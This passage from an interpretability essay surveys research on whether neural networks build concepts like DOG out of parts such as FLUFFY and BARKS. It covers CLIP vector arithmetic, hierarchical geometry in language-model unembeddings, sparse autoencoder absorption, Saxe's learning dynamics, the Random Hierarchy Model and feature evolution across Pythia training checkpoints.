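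Captions need another control because "a fluffy dog" and "a fluffy cat" share a word. A program that added up a fixed vector for each word would pass the test perfectly without representing anything about coats. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that in many of their examples, the repeated words already reflect the structure. They also plotted CLIP's vectors for "king", "queen", "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl", where no word repeats, and again found roughly parallel edges.

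### Attributes and objects in CLIP

Trager and colleagues tested ideal words by using them to label photographs. To identify the attribute and the object in a picture, CLIP normally compares the picture with a caption for every possible pair. They replaced these captions with one ideal word for each attribute and one for each object. For comparison, they tried what they call "real words", which are the vectors for captions that mention only the attribute or only the object. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

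| Collection and task | Every pair | Real words | Ideal words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-States, attribute | 16.2 | 19.3 | 21.4 |
| MIT-States, object | 47.8 | 49.3 | 50.8 |
| MIT-States, both correct | 7.7 | 10.0 | 11.5 |
| UT Zappos, attribute | 17.1 | 10.3 | 19.2 |
| UT Zappos, object | 55.7 | 51.0 | 55.3 |
| UT Zappos, both correct | 12.4 | 8.4 | 10.8 |

On MIT-States, the additive vectors did better than the originals, although there were about 78 times fewer of them. On UT Zappos, they were slightly worse at getting both labels right. So the approximation keeps most of what CLIP uses for this task, but the accuracies are so low that the test can't show how closely the additive vectors match the originals.

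Addition fails when one word changes the meaning of another. "Hot" describes temperature in "hot soup" but not in "hot dog", so no single vector for HOT could turn both SOUP into HOT SOUP and DOG into HOT DOG. Trager and colleagues gave an image generator the ordinary vector for "green house", and its pictures were influenced by the meaning "greenhouse". When they instead added HOUSE to a vector for GREEN averaged over several objects, the generator produced houses that were green.

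Exact addition would also make binding, the matching of each attribute to its object, impossible. Given a picture of a brown dog and a white cat, CLIP should score "a brown dog" above "a white dog", and "a white cat" above "a brown cat". If the caption vectors are additive, both comparisons depend on the same number, the dot product of the picture's vector with BROWN minus WHITE. That number favours the same colour for both animals, so CLIP must get one of the comparisons wrong. Trager and colleagues prove more generally that caption vectors can be sums of attribute and object vectors only if the model treats the attribute and the object as independent given the picture. CLIP's errors with swapped attributes are what we would expect if its caption vectors were close to additive.

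Even a perfectly additive FLUFFY DOG wouldn't show that DOG itself contains BARKS, because DOG enters the sum as a single unanalysed term.

### New combinations of known attributes

If attribute vectors add, a network should be able to handle combinations of attributes that were not in its training data. In the table of cats and dogs, the two cats differ by (2, 0). A classifier trained only on cats could detect fluffiness from the first entry, and this would also work for dogs, because fluffy dogs have a 2 there too. If a fluffy coat instead changed a dog's vector by (0, 2), the first entry would be 0 for all dogs, and the same classifier would label every fluffy dog as smooth.

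We can also predict the fluffy dog's vector from the other three combinations: (2, 0) + (0, 2) − (0, 0) = (2, 2). The real vector is (2, 3), so the prediction is off by 1, four times the earlier approximation's error of 0.25. The earlier error was smaller because the averages included the fluffy dog's own vector. The labelling results for CLIP have the same limitation, since each ideal word is an average over all the captions, including the one for the correct pair. These results show that CLIP's vectors can be compressed, but they don't test new combinations.

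Another of Trager and colleagues' experiments comes closer. They used photographs of 100 individual fashion items, with five example pictures of each, and searched for a particular item in a given context, such as one particular shirt worn by a person sitting on a couch. They took the text vector for a person wearing a shirt on a couch, subtracted the average image vector for shirts, and added the average image vector for the shirt they wanted. They measured performance by mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 when the correct picture comes first in the search results, 1/2 when it comes second, and so on. This method scored 37.0%, compared with 17.6% for the text alone and 28.4% for PALAVRA, an earlier method that trains a new word for each item. None of the vectors used had combined the item with that context, so the result is evidence that differences between vectors carry over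 from one context to another.

They also tested CLIP on photographs of birds against land or water. Overall accuracy was 84.4 per cent, but for the worst combination of bird and background it was only 45.3. Averaging each bird's caption vectors over the backgrounds raised the overall figure to 88.0 and the worst to 64.6. A more elaborate method raised the worst to 68.8. On photographs of people with blond or dark hair, averaging over gender raised the worst figure from 72.8 to 83.9 but lowered the overall figure from 87.6 to 85.5.

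CLIP learnt from a vast number of captioned pictures, so its training data probably included these combinations, though they may be rare. A strict test would train the network on data with every fluffy dog removed, then check whether its vector for a fluffy dog matched the one predicted from cats and smooth dogs.

### DOG as ANIMAL plus something else

Finding out what DOG contains requires comparing it with other concepts that should share its parts. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) did this for kinds of things in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They studied more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words by category, in the language models Gemma and LLaMA-3.

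Park and colleagues worked with the last step of these models, where each token in the vocabulary has a fixed vector called an unembedding. The model scores "dog" as the next word by taking the dot product of its final activation vector and the unembedding for "dog". Before analysing the unembeddings, the researchers applied whitening, a transformation that makes the vectors vary equally in every direction.

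They define the vector for ANIMAL by what happens when one adds it to the model's activations. It should make animal words more likely without favouring one animal over another. If "dog" had a larger dot product with it than "cat", the vector would also push the model from cats towards dogs, and it would be partly a DOG vector. So every animal word must have the same dot product with ANIMAL, and every other word must have a dot product of zero. From this definition, they prove that

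ANIMAL · (DOG − ANIMAL) = 0.

The DOG vector is the ANIMAL vector plus a component at right angles to it. For instance, if ANIMAL is (1, 0, 0), MAMMAL could be (1, 0.7, 0) and DOG could be (1, 0.7, 0.9).

To check that such vectors exist, Park and colleagues estimated each one from 70 per cent of a category's words and tested it on the other 30 per cent. The theory predicts a score of 1 for members of the category and 0 for other words. The held-out members scored close to 1, and random words scored close to 0. When they shuffled the unembeddings among the words, the held-out members also fell to about 0. Animal words therefore share a component that researchers can estimate from some of them and detect in the rest.

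They also calculated how adding a vector would change the model's choice of words. Moving from PLANT towards ANIMAL raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average, and changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by an average of only −0.06. But the second figure had a standard deviation of 1.22, so the odds for many individual pairs of words changed considerably. The change is a dot product between fixed vectors, so it is the same for every text. It therefore describes the output vocabulary and gives little evidence of how the model arrives at the word "dog".

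### How much of the geometry is automatic

*Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a critique of the paper's first version, argues that the right angles would appear in almost any data. It found similar patterns for categories of random objects and for untrained unembeddings. Part of the reason is that random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. In Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two of them typically has a magnitude of about 0.02.

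There is also a simpler reason: even meaningless categories can pass the test if the child's words are a subset of the parent's. Suppose the vectors for "dog", "sandwich", "running", "France", "scientist" and "diamond" have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Let the parent category be the average of all six, and the child the average of the first three. Each of the three shared words contributes 1/6 × 1/3 to the dot product of parent and child, for a total of 1/6. The dot product of the parent with itself is 6 × 1/36, also 1/6. So parent · (child − parent) = 0, which is exactly what the test requires.

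In a reply, Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and described those added in the second version. One replaced each concept's parent with a randomly chosen concept, and the right angles disappeared. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if the child and the random parent have nothing in common, parent · (child − parent) equals minus the squared length of the parent and can't be zero. The result shows that the child has to be related to the parent, but being a subset of the parent would be enough to produce the right angles.

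The other control deals with the subset problem. Park and colleagues estimated the child and the parent from separately chosen samples of 70 per cent of their words, so the child's sample was no longer a subset of the parent's. With shuffled unembeddings, the right angles disappeared and the cosine was −0.2, which the researchers argue is far from trivial in so many dimensions. With the real unembeddings, the cosine stayed near zero, probably because leaving out some animal words hardly changes the average when the remaining ones resemble them. That resemblance does depend on meaning, or at least on how people use the words.

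Park also disputed the critique's finding that JOY and SADNESS were at right angles, arguing that the critique's plot didn't use an estimated vector for JOY. When both vectors were estimated from the critique's own word lists, their cosine was 0.22.

Comparing siblings such as MAMMAL and BIRD avoids the subset problem, since no word belongs to both. Their vectors should still be similar if both contain ANIMAL. Park and colleagues found that sibling vectors in Gemma were similar, and that shuffling the unembeddings made them almost unrelated. This is better evidence for a shared component than the right angles are.

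### A hierarchy from word counts

A model doesn't need any special machinery for hierarchies to end up with this geometry. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive it from how often words appear near one another. For words *i* and *j*, they use the score

*M* = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / ½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ),

where *P*ᵢⱼ is the probability of finding the two words together, and *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ are the probabilities of finding each one. The score is 0 if the words appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they do so three times as often. Averaged over many pairs, it fell roughly exponentially with the distance between the words in WordNet.

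Word2vec, an older and much simpler method than a language model, in effect gives words vectors whose dot products approximate these scores. Suppose a word scores 1 with itself, 0.5 with its closest relative and 0.1 with the other two words in a list of four. These vectors reproduce the scores, apart from rounding:

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| Dog | (0.65, 0.57, 0.50, 0) |
| Wolf | (0.65, 0.57, −0.50, 0) |
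| Rose | (0.65, −0.57, 0, 0.50) |
| Tulip | (0.65, −0.57, 0, −0.50) |

The first entry is the same for all four. The second separates animals from plants, the third separates dogs from wolves, and the fourth separates roses from tulips. "Dog" has an ANIMAL component and another component at right angles to it, although the only input was a table of scores. Nava and Wyart prove that, in an idealised tree where each category has two branches, the main directions of variation separate the broadest branches first and then finer and finer ones. They also found this pattern in word2vec and in the unembeddings of Gemma 2B.

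So the containment claim may hold for DOG and ANIMAL even if the model never assembles DOG from simpler representations. "Dog" could have an ANIMAL component just because people write about dogs in much the same contexts as other animals. Language models might still use this component, but its presence doesn't show that they computed DOG from it.

These studies also don't explain what remains of DOG after ANIMAL is subtracted. The remaining vector distinguishes dogs from other animals, but it might be the sum of FLUFFY and BARKS, or a single direction that means only "dog". Park and colleagues also acknowledge that their method doesn't extend to earlier layers, where a model would have to do any assembling. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) adds that their method can't handle names of more than one token, such as "Babe Ruth" as an instance of BASEBALL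 PLAYER, and proposes a method for intermediate layers that can handle them.

### How sparse dictionaries can hide the parts

Instead of testing parts chosen in advance, researchers can search a large dictionary of vectors for a few that add up to the one they want to explain. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) does this for CLIP's image vectors, with a fixed dictionary made from CLIP's text vectors for a list of concepts. As *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) sets out the method, it chooses the weights *c* that minimise

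‖*a* − *Dc*‖² + λ‖*c*‖₁,

where *a* is the image vector and each column of *D* is one dictionary vector, or atom. The first term is the error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the weights, and λ sets how much they count. Increasing λ gives a shorter explanation that fits less well.

This preference for short explanations can hide the parts of DOG. Let the dictionary contain FLUFFY = (1, 0), BARKS = (0, 1) and DOG = (1, 1), and let the image vector be (1, 1). Both FLUFFY + BARKS and DOG alone reproduce the vector exactly, but the method will choose DOG because its weight is 1, while the other two weights add up to 2. Shortening the DOG atom to length 1 raises its weight to 1.41, which is still less than 2. The answer "dog" is correct, but it doesn't show that the vector is also the sum of FLUFFY and BARKS.

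A sparse autoencoder also learns the dictionary. Its encoder computes the weights from a layer's activations, and its decoder multiplies the atoms by those weights and adds the results. Training adjusts both to reconstruct many activations accurately, using few atoms for each. The atoms therefore depend on which combinations are common in the data.

Suppose the data contain only silent sheep, with the vector (1, 0), and fluffy, barking dogs, with the vector (1, 1). The autoencoder has two atoms, each of length 1. The table compares the total weight that two possible dictionaries need.

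| Input | Atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Atoms (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) |
|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 1 | 1 |
| Dog | 2 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the inputs, but training will favour the second. It has no atom for BARKS, because nothing in the data barks without also being fluffy. Its FLUFFY atom is active for sheep but not for dogs, because the DOG atom already includes the fluffy component. This is called absorption, and is one of the subjects of *A is for Absorption* (Chanin and colleagues, 2024). A researcher who looked only at which atoms were active might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't represent dogs as fluffy.

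The decomposition also depends on how many atoms the dictionary has. A larger dictionary may replace a single DOG atom with several, perhaps for fluffy dogs, smooth dogs and puppies, which is known as feature splitting. Neither dictionary is the correct one, so we can't find out how many parts DOG has by counting the atoms involved in recognising a dog.

Concept hierarchies make these problems worse. Park and colleagues note that the vectors for ANIMAL, MAMMAL and BIRD overlap heavily, which could make them hard for a sparse autoencoder to separate. They suggest looking for ANIMAL, MAMMAL − ANIMAL and BIRD − ANIMAL instead, which would overlap much less. But representing a mammal would then take two dictionary atoms instead of one, which an ordinary sparsity penalty would discourage.

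An inactive FLUFFY atom is therefore poor evidence that DOG lacks FLUFFY. In the example, the dot product of the two atoms is 0.71, which at least suggests that one is part of the other. Comparing or decomposing the atoms can reveal relations that don't show in which atoms are active.

Even a good dictionary describes only the activations, and the network may not use all the information in them. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun et al., 2026) proposes analysing a different vector, the centroid. Each entry of the centroid measures how much the sum of a layer's outputs would change if the corresponding input entry changed slightly. If the outputs don't depend on the input entry for FLUFFY, that entry of the centroid is zero for every input, however much the activation varies. The paper reports that, for pictures of clothes tinted in ten colours, centroids were less likely than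 activations to suggest spurious features. It also reports other benefits, including sparser dictionaries for DINO, an image model.

### Neurons shared by the days of the week

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, look for parts in the neurons of a language model's feed-forward layers. They record the activations for a large number of tokens in a matrix *A*, with one row for each neuron and one column for each token, and approximate it as

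*A* ≈ *ZY*.

Each column of *Z* is a feature, made of a small group of neurons that tend to be active together. *Y* gives the amount of each feature in each token. These amounts can't be negative, so features build up a token's activity by addition. Shafran and colleagues used features to steer what the models wrote, and used another language model to judge the results. Their features worked better than those of sparse autoencoders in every layer they tested.

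They then applied the same method to the features themselves, allowing fewer groups each time. In GPT-2 Small, features for individual days merged into features for parts of the week, and then into one for days in general. This is the reverse of feature splitting, and it happens because the features for different days share many of their neurons. The features for Saturday and Sunday share more neurons with each other than with the features for the other five days.

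To test what these neurons do, Shafran and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large the words "I think that" and amplified one group of neurons at a time. One group contained the neurons common to all seven days, and each of the others contained the neurons exclusive to one day. The table shows how the scores for the names of the days changed.

| Neurons amplified | Change for that day | Changes for the other days |
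|---|---|---|
| Monday only | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Tuesday only | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Wednesday only | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Thursday only | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Friday only | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday only | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| Sunday only | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |

The shared neurons raised the scores of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. This is stronger evidence than the geometry of unembeddings because it comes from changing activity inside the network. It suggests that TUESDAY contains a general representation of days, which the model also uses for the other six days.

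If the effects of the groups added up, amplifying the shared neurons and Tuesday's own together would raise "Tuesday" by 6.2 and "Monday" by 2.5. Shafran and colleagues amplified the groups separately, so they didn't test this. In the separate results, Tuesday's own neurons mainly suppress the other days and hardly promote "Tuesday". TUESDAY looks like DAY plus whatever rules out the other days, which is closer to Stecher's differentiation than to assembly.

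Dogs, unlike days of the week, share different attributes with different animals. Sheep are also fluffy, and seals also bark. If DOG and SEAL shared a group of neurons that SHEEP lacked, and amplifying that group made the model more likely to write about barking, the group would be a much better candidate for the constituent BARKS.

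## Are the parts learned before the whole?

A network must have FLUFFY and BARKS before it can assemble DOG from them. Differentiation goes roughly the other way, with the network learning something like ANIMAL first and splitting DOG off from it later. Stecher connects the two processes with rival theories of how people learn. In enrichment theory, learners start with simple perceptual representations and build more abstract ones from them, while in specificity theory they start with abstract representations and refine them. Researchers can't tell from the finished network which process occurred, so they need evidence from mathematical models of training and from copies of a network saved during training.

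### Rumelhart's network

The best-known evidence for differentiation comes from a small network that the psychologist David Rumelhart designed to store facts about plants and animals. It takes an item and a relation as input and outputs the attributes that complete the statement. Given "canary" and "can", it should output "fly", and given "canary" and "has", "wings". The researchers label the relations, so the network doesn't have to learn that "can" differs from "has". Each item has its own input unit, so nothing in the input makes a canary more like a salmon than like an oak. If the network comes to represent canaries and salmon similarly, it must have learnt to do so from their attributes.

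Timothy Rogers and James McClelland studied how the representations in such a network develop. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) reports that the hidden layer first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual items from each other. Psychologists have long argued that young children's concepts develop in a similar order.

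### Why the broad distinctions come first

Saxe and colleagues explained this order with an even simpler network, which has no relation inputs and no cut-off at zero. One set of weights, *W*₁, connects the items to a hidden layer, and another, *W*₂, connects the hidden layer to the attributes. For an item *x*, the network predicts the attributes

*ŷ* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*.

Without a cut-off, the second layer doesn't expand what the network can compute, but it changes how the network learns, because the effect of changing one layer's weights depends on how large the other layer's weights already are.

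What the network learns depends on the input-output correlation matrix, Σ, which records how strongly each attribute goes with each item. Like any matrix, it can be split into a sum of simple terms:

Σ = *s*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *s*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each term describes one distinction among the items. The vector *v* places the items on either side of the distinction, *u* gives the attributes that go with each side, and the singular value *s* measures how much of the data the distinction accounts for.

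Take four items and seven attributes, where 1 means that the item has the attribute. (Saxe and colleagues work through a similar table with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose.)

| | Dog | Cat | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Barks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Meows | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has acorns | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has thorns | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

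We can use the table itself as Σ, since dividing it by the number of items would only change the unit of time. Its strongest term covers what the four items have in common and has a singular value of √7, or about 2.65. The next term separates animals from plants and has a value of √3, or about 1.73. Two weaker terms each have a value of 1; one separates the dog from the cat, and the other separates the oak from the rose. The animal-plant term is stronger than these two because it involves all four items and more of the attributes.

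If the weights start out small, so that each distinction begins with a strength of ε, the time the network needs to learn a distinction is approximately

*t* = (τ/*s*) ln(*s*/ε),

where τ depends on the learning rate. For a network with a single layer of weights, the formula is τ ln(*s*/ε), without the division by *s*. With ε = 0.01, the times in units of τ are:

| Distinction | *s* | Two layers | One layer |
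|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 2.65 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| Animals and plants | 1.73 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| Dog and cat, or oak and rose | 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

The two-layer network learns the broad distinctions well before the narrow ones. The one-layer network learns them all in about the same time, and the stronger ones take slightly longer only because they have further to rise. In the two-layer network, each layer's weights grow at a rate proportional to the size of the other's. The network therefore learns each distinction slowly at first and then quickly, and the quick phase starts sooner for stronger distinctions.

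The network makes some odd predictions at the intermediate stages. The next table gives its prediction for "barks", assuming for simplicity that it finishes learning each distinction before starting the next.

| Distinctions learnt so far | Dog | Cat | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| What all four share | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Animals and plants | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
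| Dog and cat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For a while, the network associates barking with cats as strongly as with dogs, although no training example paired a cat with barking. Saxe and colleagues found the same effect with their own items, where the prediction that a salmon can fly rises and then falls. They compare this with false beliefs that children can't have learnt from direct experience, such as that worms have bones. They also prove that the one-layer network never goes through such a stage.

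The hidden layer develops in the same way. Dog and cat have the same representation until the network learns to separate them. DOG then gains a component for barking as opposed to meowing, which is added to the network's existing representation of animals. This process is differentiation, and the hidden layer never has a separate BARKS that later becomes part of DOG.

### How much this says about recognising dogs

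The network's task makes it almost impossible to assemble DOG from simpler parts. The network receives the item as input and predicts its attributes, so BARKS is an output and can't also be evidence for DOG. A network that recognises dogs does the opposite, using attributes such as fur or barking to identify the item. The theory therefore applies more directly to how a network learns facts about dogs than to how it learns to detect them.

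The broad-to-narrow order also depends on the data. The network learns stronger distinctions sooner, and broader distinctions are usually, but not always, stronger. In the table, the network would separate the dog from the cat before it separated animals from plants only if dogs had less in common with cats than with oaks and roses. Saxe and colleagues show that when categories at an intermediate level, such as birds, differ enough from one another, the network learns the distinctions at that level first because they are the strongest. This would fit the finding that people often learn the names of such categories earliest.

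In another part of the theory, neither the parts nor the whole comes first. Suppose there are *N*ₒ items and *N*_f attributes, and a hidden category in which *K*ₒ of the items tend to share *K*_f of the attributes. An item in the category has each of these attributes with probability *p*, while elsewhere the probability is *q*. Saxe and colleagues define the category's coherence as

*C* = [(*p* − *q*)² / *q*(1 − *q*)] × *K*ₒ*K*_f / √(*N*ₒ*N*_f),

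and show that the network learns nothing about the category unless *C* is greater than 1. With 1,000 items, 1,600 attributes and a value of 1 for the expression in square brackets, a category of 40 items with 40 shared attributes has a coherence of 1.26, so the network can find it. If only two attributes defined the category, say FLUFFY and BARKS, it would need to include at least 633 of the 1,000 items. It could be smaller if the attributes were much more reliable.

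An old puzzle about categories is that working out which items are dogs and working out which attributes matter each depend on the other. The network avoids this circularity by learning both at once from how the attributes vary together.

### Learning which low-level parts are equivalent

A more relevant model for image recognition gives the network small features and has it predict the category. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduces the Random Hierarchy Model, a family of artificial tasks of this kind. To generate an example, a program picks a category and replaces it with a short list of high-level features. It then replaces each of those with a list of lower-level features, and so on for *L* levels. At each step it chooses from *m* equivalent lists, which the researchers call synonyms. DOG might become a head and a body,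 and the head might become either pointed ears and a snout or floppy ears and a snout. No list can stand for two different things. The network receives only the lowest level and the category, so it has to discover the levels in between.

Cagnetta and colleagues found that networks with more layers than the task has levels learn it from about

*P** = *n*_c *m*^*L*

examples, where *n*_c is the number of categories. With eight categories, three levels and eight synonyms for each feature, that is 8 × 8³ = 4,096. If every list has two entries, there are almost 17 million possible examples. Networks with only two layers had to train on a large fraction of all the possible examples, and the total grows exponentially with the size of the input. The researchers also tried plausible values for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. They got between about 1,000 and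 30,000 examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need.

The deep networks succeed by learning to ignore differences between synonyms. Cagnetta and colleagues measured this by replacing features in an input with their synonyms. They calculated a layer's sensitivity by dividing the average squared change in its activations by the average squared distance between its activations for two unrelated inputs. If these averages were 0.2 and 4, the sensitivity would be 0.05. After enough training examples, the second layer hardly responded to exchanges at the lowest level, the third layer hardly responded to exchanges one level up, and so on. The trained network therefore groups small parts in early layers and larger ones in later layers, as we would expect if it assembled the whole from its parts.

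But it doesn't acquire these groups one level at a time. As the researchers increased the number of training examples, the sensitivities at all levels fell together. There was no size of training set that was enough for the network to learn about ears but not about heads. (They compared networks trained on different amounts of data, so within a single training run the lower levels might still come slightly earlier.)

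The reason is that the network learns about the parts from the category labels. Suppose pointed ears with a snout and floppy ears with a snout both appear mostly in pictures of dogs and occasionally in pictures of foxes, in the same proportions. The network can then group the two combinations because they predict the same categories equally well. With *v* different features at each level, the relative size of the differences between categories is about √(*mv*/*m*^*L*), and the random error in estimating them from *P* examples is about √(*n*_c*mv*/*P*). The two are equal when *P* = *n*_c*m*^*L*, which is the number of examples the trained networks needed.

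To test this explanation, Cagnetta and colleagues changed the rules so that no individual part gave any information about the category. The task kept the same levels, but even deep networks with a matching structure failed after training on more than 90 per cent of the possible examples. If FLUFFY and BARKS were evidence for a dog only in combination, a network would have great difficulty learning DOG from labelled examples, even if the rule looked simple to us.

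The causal order during training can differ from the order during recognition. In the trained network, the ears contribute to HEAD and HEAD contributes to DOG, but during training the label "dog" led the network to group the ears. Stecher's definition of assembly requires constituents that already existed, whereas here the network develops the constituents and the whole in response to the same labels.

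*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a deep convolutional network can learn these tasks from roughly *m*^*L* examples. The network learns the parts first, but only because the researchers train it one layer at a time, starting with the layer closest to the input. Each layer learns from the category label, so this method also relies on the parts being informative about the whole. Each layer only has to learn substitutes for the original rules that the next layer can use, since the rules themselves generally can't be recovered from the inputs and labels alone. A network might therefore reach DOG through intermediate features that don't correspond to a head or a body.

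### Parts that remain when the category changes

If parts and wholes are separate pieces of information, it should be possible to change an animal's category while keeping some of its parts. *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart, 2024) reports this in a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by gradually removing noise. The researchers added noise to a photograph, stopped partway, and had the model remove the noise.

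With a little noise, only details such as the eyes changed. At a certain level of noise, the picture's category suddenly changed as well, but parts of the original often survived. One photograph of a dog turned into a jaguar with the dog's paws and ears, and a car turned into a sofa whose armrests were shaped like its headlights.

Sclocchi and colleagues measured the effect on 10,000 ImageNet photographs by comparing a separate image-recognition network's activations for the original and generated pictures. At low noise, the early layers changed most. Around the noise level where the category changed, the similarity in the final layer dropped sharply, while the early layers changed smoothly and ended up the most similar. The researchers derived the same pattern from a version of the Random Hierarchy Model, in which the chance of recovering the category collapses at a particular noise level,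 while the chance of recovering a low-level feature declines gradually.

The experiment shows that a generator can reuse a dog's ears in another animal. However, noise level doesn't correspond to training time, and the results don't show whether the model learnt about ears before dogs. The similarity in early layers could also reflect colours and contours more than recognisable parts, so the paws and ears in individual pictures are the most direct evidence of reuse.

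### Tracking features while a language model trains

Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a language model saved at different stages of its training. Each model in the Pythia family has 154 of them, from before training to step 143,000. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) follows features through 32 of these checkpoints in two Pythia models, one with 160 million parameters and one with 6.9 billion.

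Ge and colleagues used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for all the checkpoints. With a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint, they would have had to work out which features in one dictionary match those in another. Each feature in a crosscoder has a single activation for a given piece of text but a different direction vector at each checkpoint. Training shrinks this vector almost to zero at checkpoints where the feature is missing, so its length shows when the feature appears and how strong it is.

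A few features existed in the random starting weights and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, less than 1 per cent of the way through training, and reached full strength at different times. Before step 1,000, the model mainly learned how common each word is and which words tend to follow which.

To see whether complex features develop later, the researchers had another language model rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 (responds to a single word) to 5 (unites many contexts under a theme). More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was a modest 0.31, so peak time accounts for a little under 10 per cent of the variation in the ratings. Moreover, a complex feature that appears late needn't be made of the simple ones that appeared early.

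A more specific case is how a model chooses between "is" and "are" after words such as "The teachers near the desk". Features for plural nouns developed first, followed by features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk". Removing a few dozen of the most important features disrupted the choice, and keeping only those features preserved it. But all these features came from the same layer, so the plural-noun features can't have been inputs to the phrase features at the same point in the text. The evidence therefore shows that the model learnt the features in sequence and used them together, but not that it built one from the other.

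Copying provides a better example of parts being learned before the whole. Previous-token features respond to whatever token came immediately before the current one. Induction features use earlier text to continue a repeated sequence. If "Fido barked" has already appeared, they become active at the next "Fido" and help predict "barked". In the larger model, previous-token features arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between 10,000 and 100,000. Earlier research had found that the components responsible for induction depend on those that handle previous tokens, so there is evidence that induction both arises later and depends on the simpler part. However, induction is a procedure for using context rather than a concept like DOG.

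*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applied the same type of method to a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, comparing checkpoints after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. Features that detected particular tokens gave way to features for whole groups, such as nouns formed from verbs, and this continued after the model's accuracy had stopped improving. This looks like Stecher's abstraction, because the later features keep what many words have in common. Some of the low-level features also faded during this time. If the same happens to concepts like FLUFFY, a network could build DOG from parts that are missing from the finished model. Ge and colleagues found that most features persist for a long time once they have formed, so such losses may be the exception.

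Particular-to-general learning and the broad-to-narrow order of Rumelhart's network may both occur in a language model, but in different places. The model receives tokens, so its simplest features are detectors for individual tokens. Its output weights have to capture which words appear in similar contexts, and there it may learn the broadest categories first. These categories produce the strongest patterns in the word co-occurrences that Nava and Wyart analysed, and according to Saxe and colleagues' formula, a model should learn the strongest patterns first.

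*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trained simple classifiers on the output weights of the smaller Pythia model to detect 35 broad categories of words from WordNet, including nouns for animals. Typical accuracy was 49.9 per cent at the start of the model's training, no better than chance, and eventually reached 87.4 per cent. All 35 categories were detectable by step 1,000, which shows that the broad categories form early. The study didn't test narrower categories such as DOG, so it doesn't show whether the broad ones form first.

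He and colleagues also found that a model can learn something before its answers show it, so using answers to date learning can give too late a date. At training step 512 of the largest Pythia model they tested, a classifier could tell almost perfectly from the activations whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. The model's choice between "is" and "are" was still at chance, because the output weights hadn't yet learnt to use that information. In small models trained for the purpose, raising the learning rate of only the output weights closed such gaps sooner, with little effect on the final result.

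Measuring the parts and the whole in different ways could easily make a network seem to have assembled a concept from its parts when it did not. Suppose a researcher detects FLUFFY with a classifier on the activations but counts DOG as learnt only when the model first answers "dog". FLUFFY will then seem to come first even if both representations formed at the same time. A fair comparison would measure both in the same way.

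How suddenly a concept appears is a separate question from what it is made of. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) reports that features for particular categories emerge at clear thresholds of training time and model size. Saxe and colleagues' theory predicts such sudden transitions, but they could also occur in assembly from parts if the network already had all the parts and then quickly learned to combine them. Ge and colleagues found that some features formed abruptly and others gradually.

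### Parts from separate networks and senses

When researchers train two networks separately and then connect them, the parts clearly came first. In 2022, Merullo and colleagues connected an image network to a language model this way, keeping both networks' weights fixed and training only a linear map from the image network's activations to the language model's input. A linear map can rotate, stretch and add features, but it has no cut-off, so it can't compute "fluffy and barks". Any such combination has to happen inside the language model, using weights it learned from text.

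Goh and colleagues reported in 2021 that some units in CLIP respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Such a unit brings together two signs of the same concept, whereas FLUFFY and BARKS are two properties of a dog. A unit that responded to photographs of dogs and to the word "dog" therefore wouldn't show that the network had combined those properties.

ImageBind, a 2023 model that represents pictures and sounds as vectors in a shared space, comes closer to Stecher's example. A user can add the vector for a picture to the vector for a sound and search for images that match both. A picture of a fluffy animal plus a recording of barking might lead to photographs of dogs. But the user does the adding, and the sum lasts only for that search. For the network itself to assemble DOG, it would need a lasting representation that both the fur and the barking activate.

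In 2024, Stecher judged that combining audio and video was still at a comparatively early stage. His example requires this combination if BARKS is to come from sound.

### Forming concepts on top of existing features

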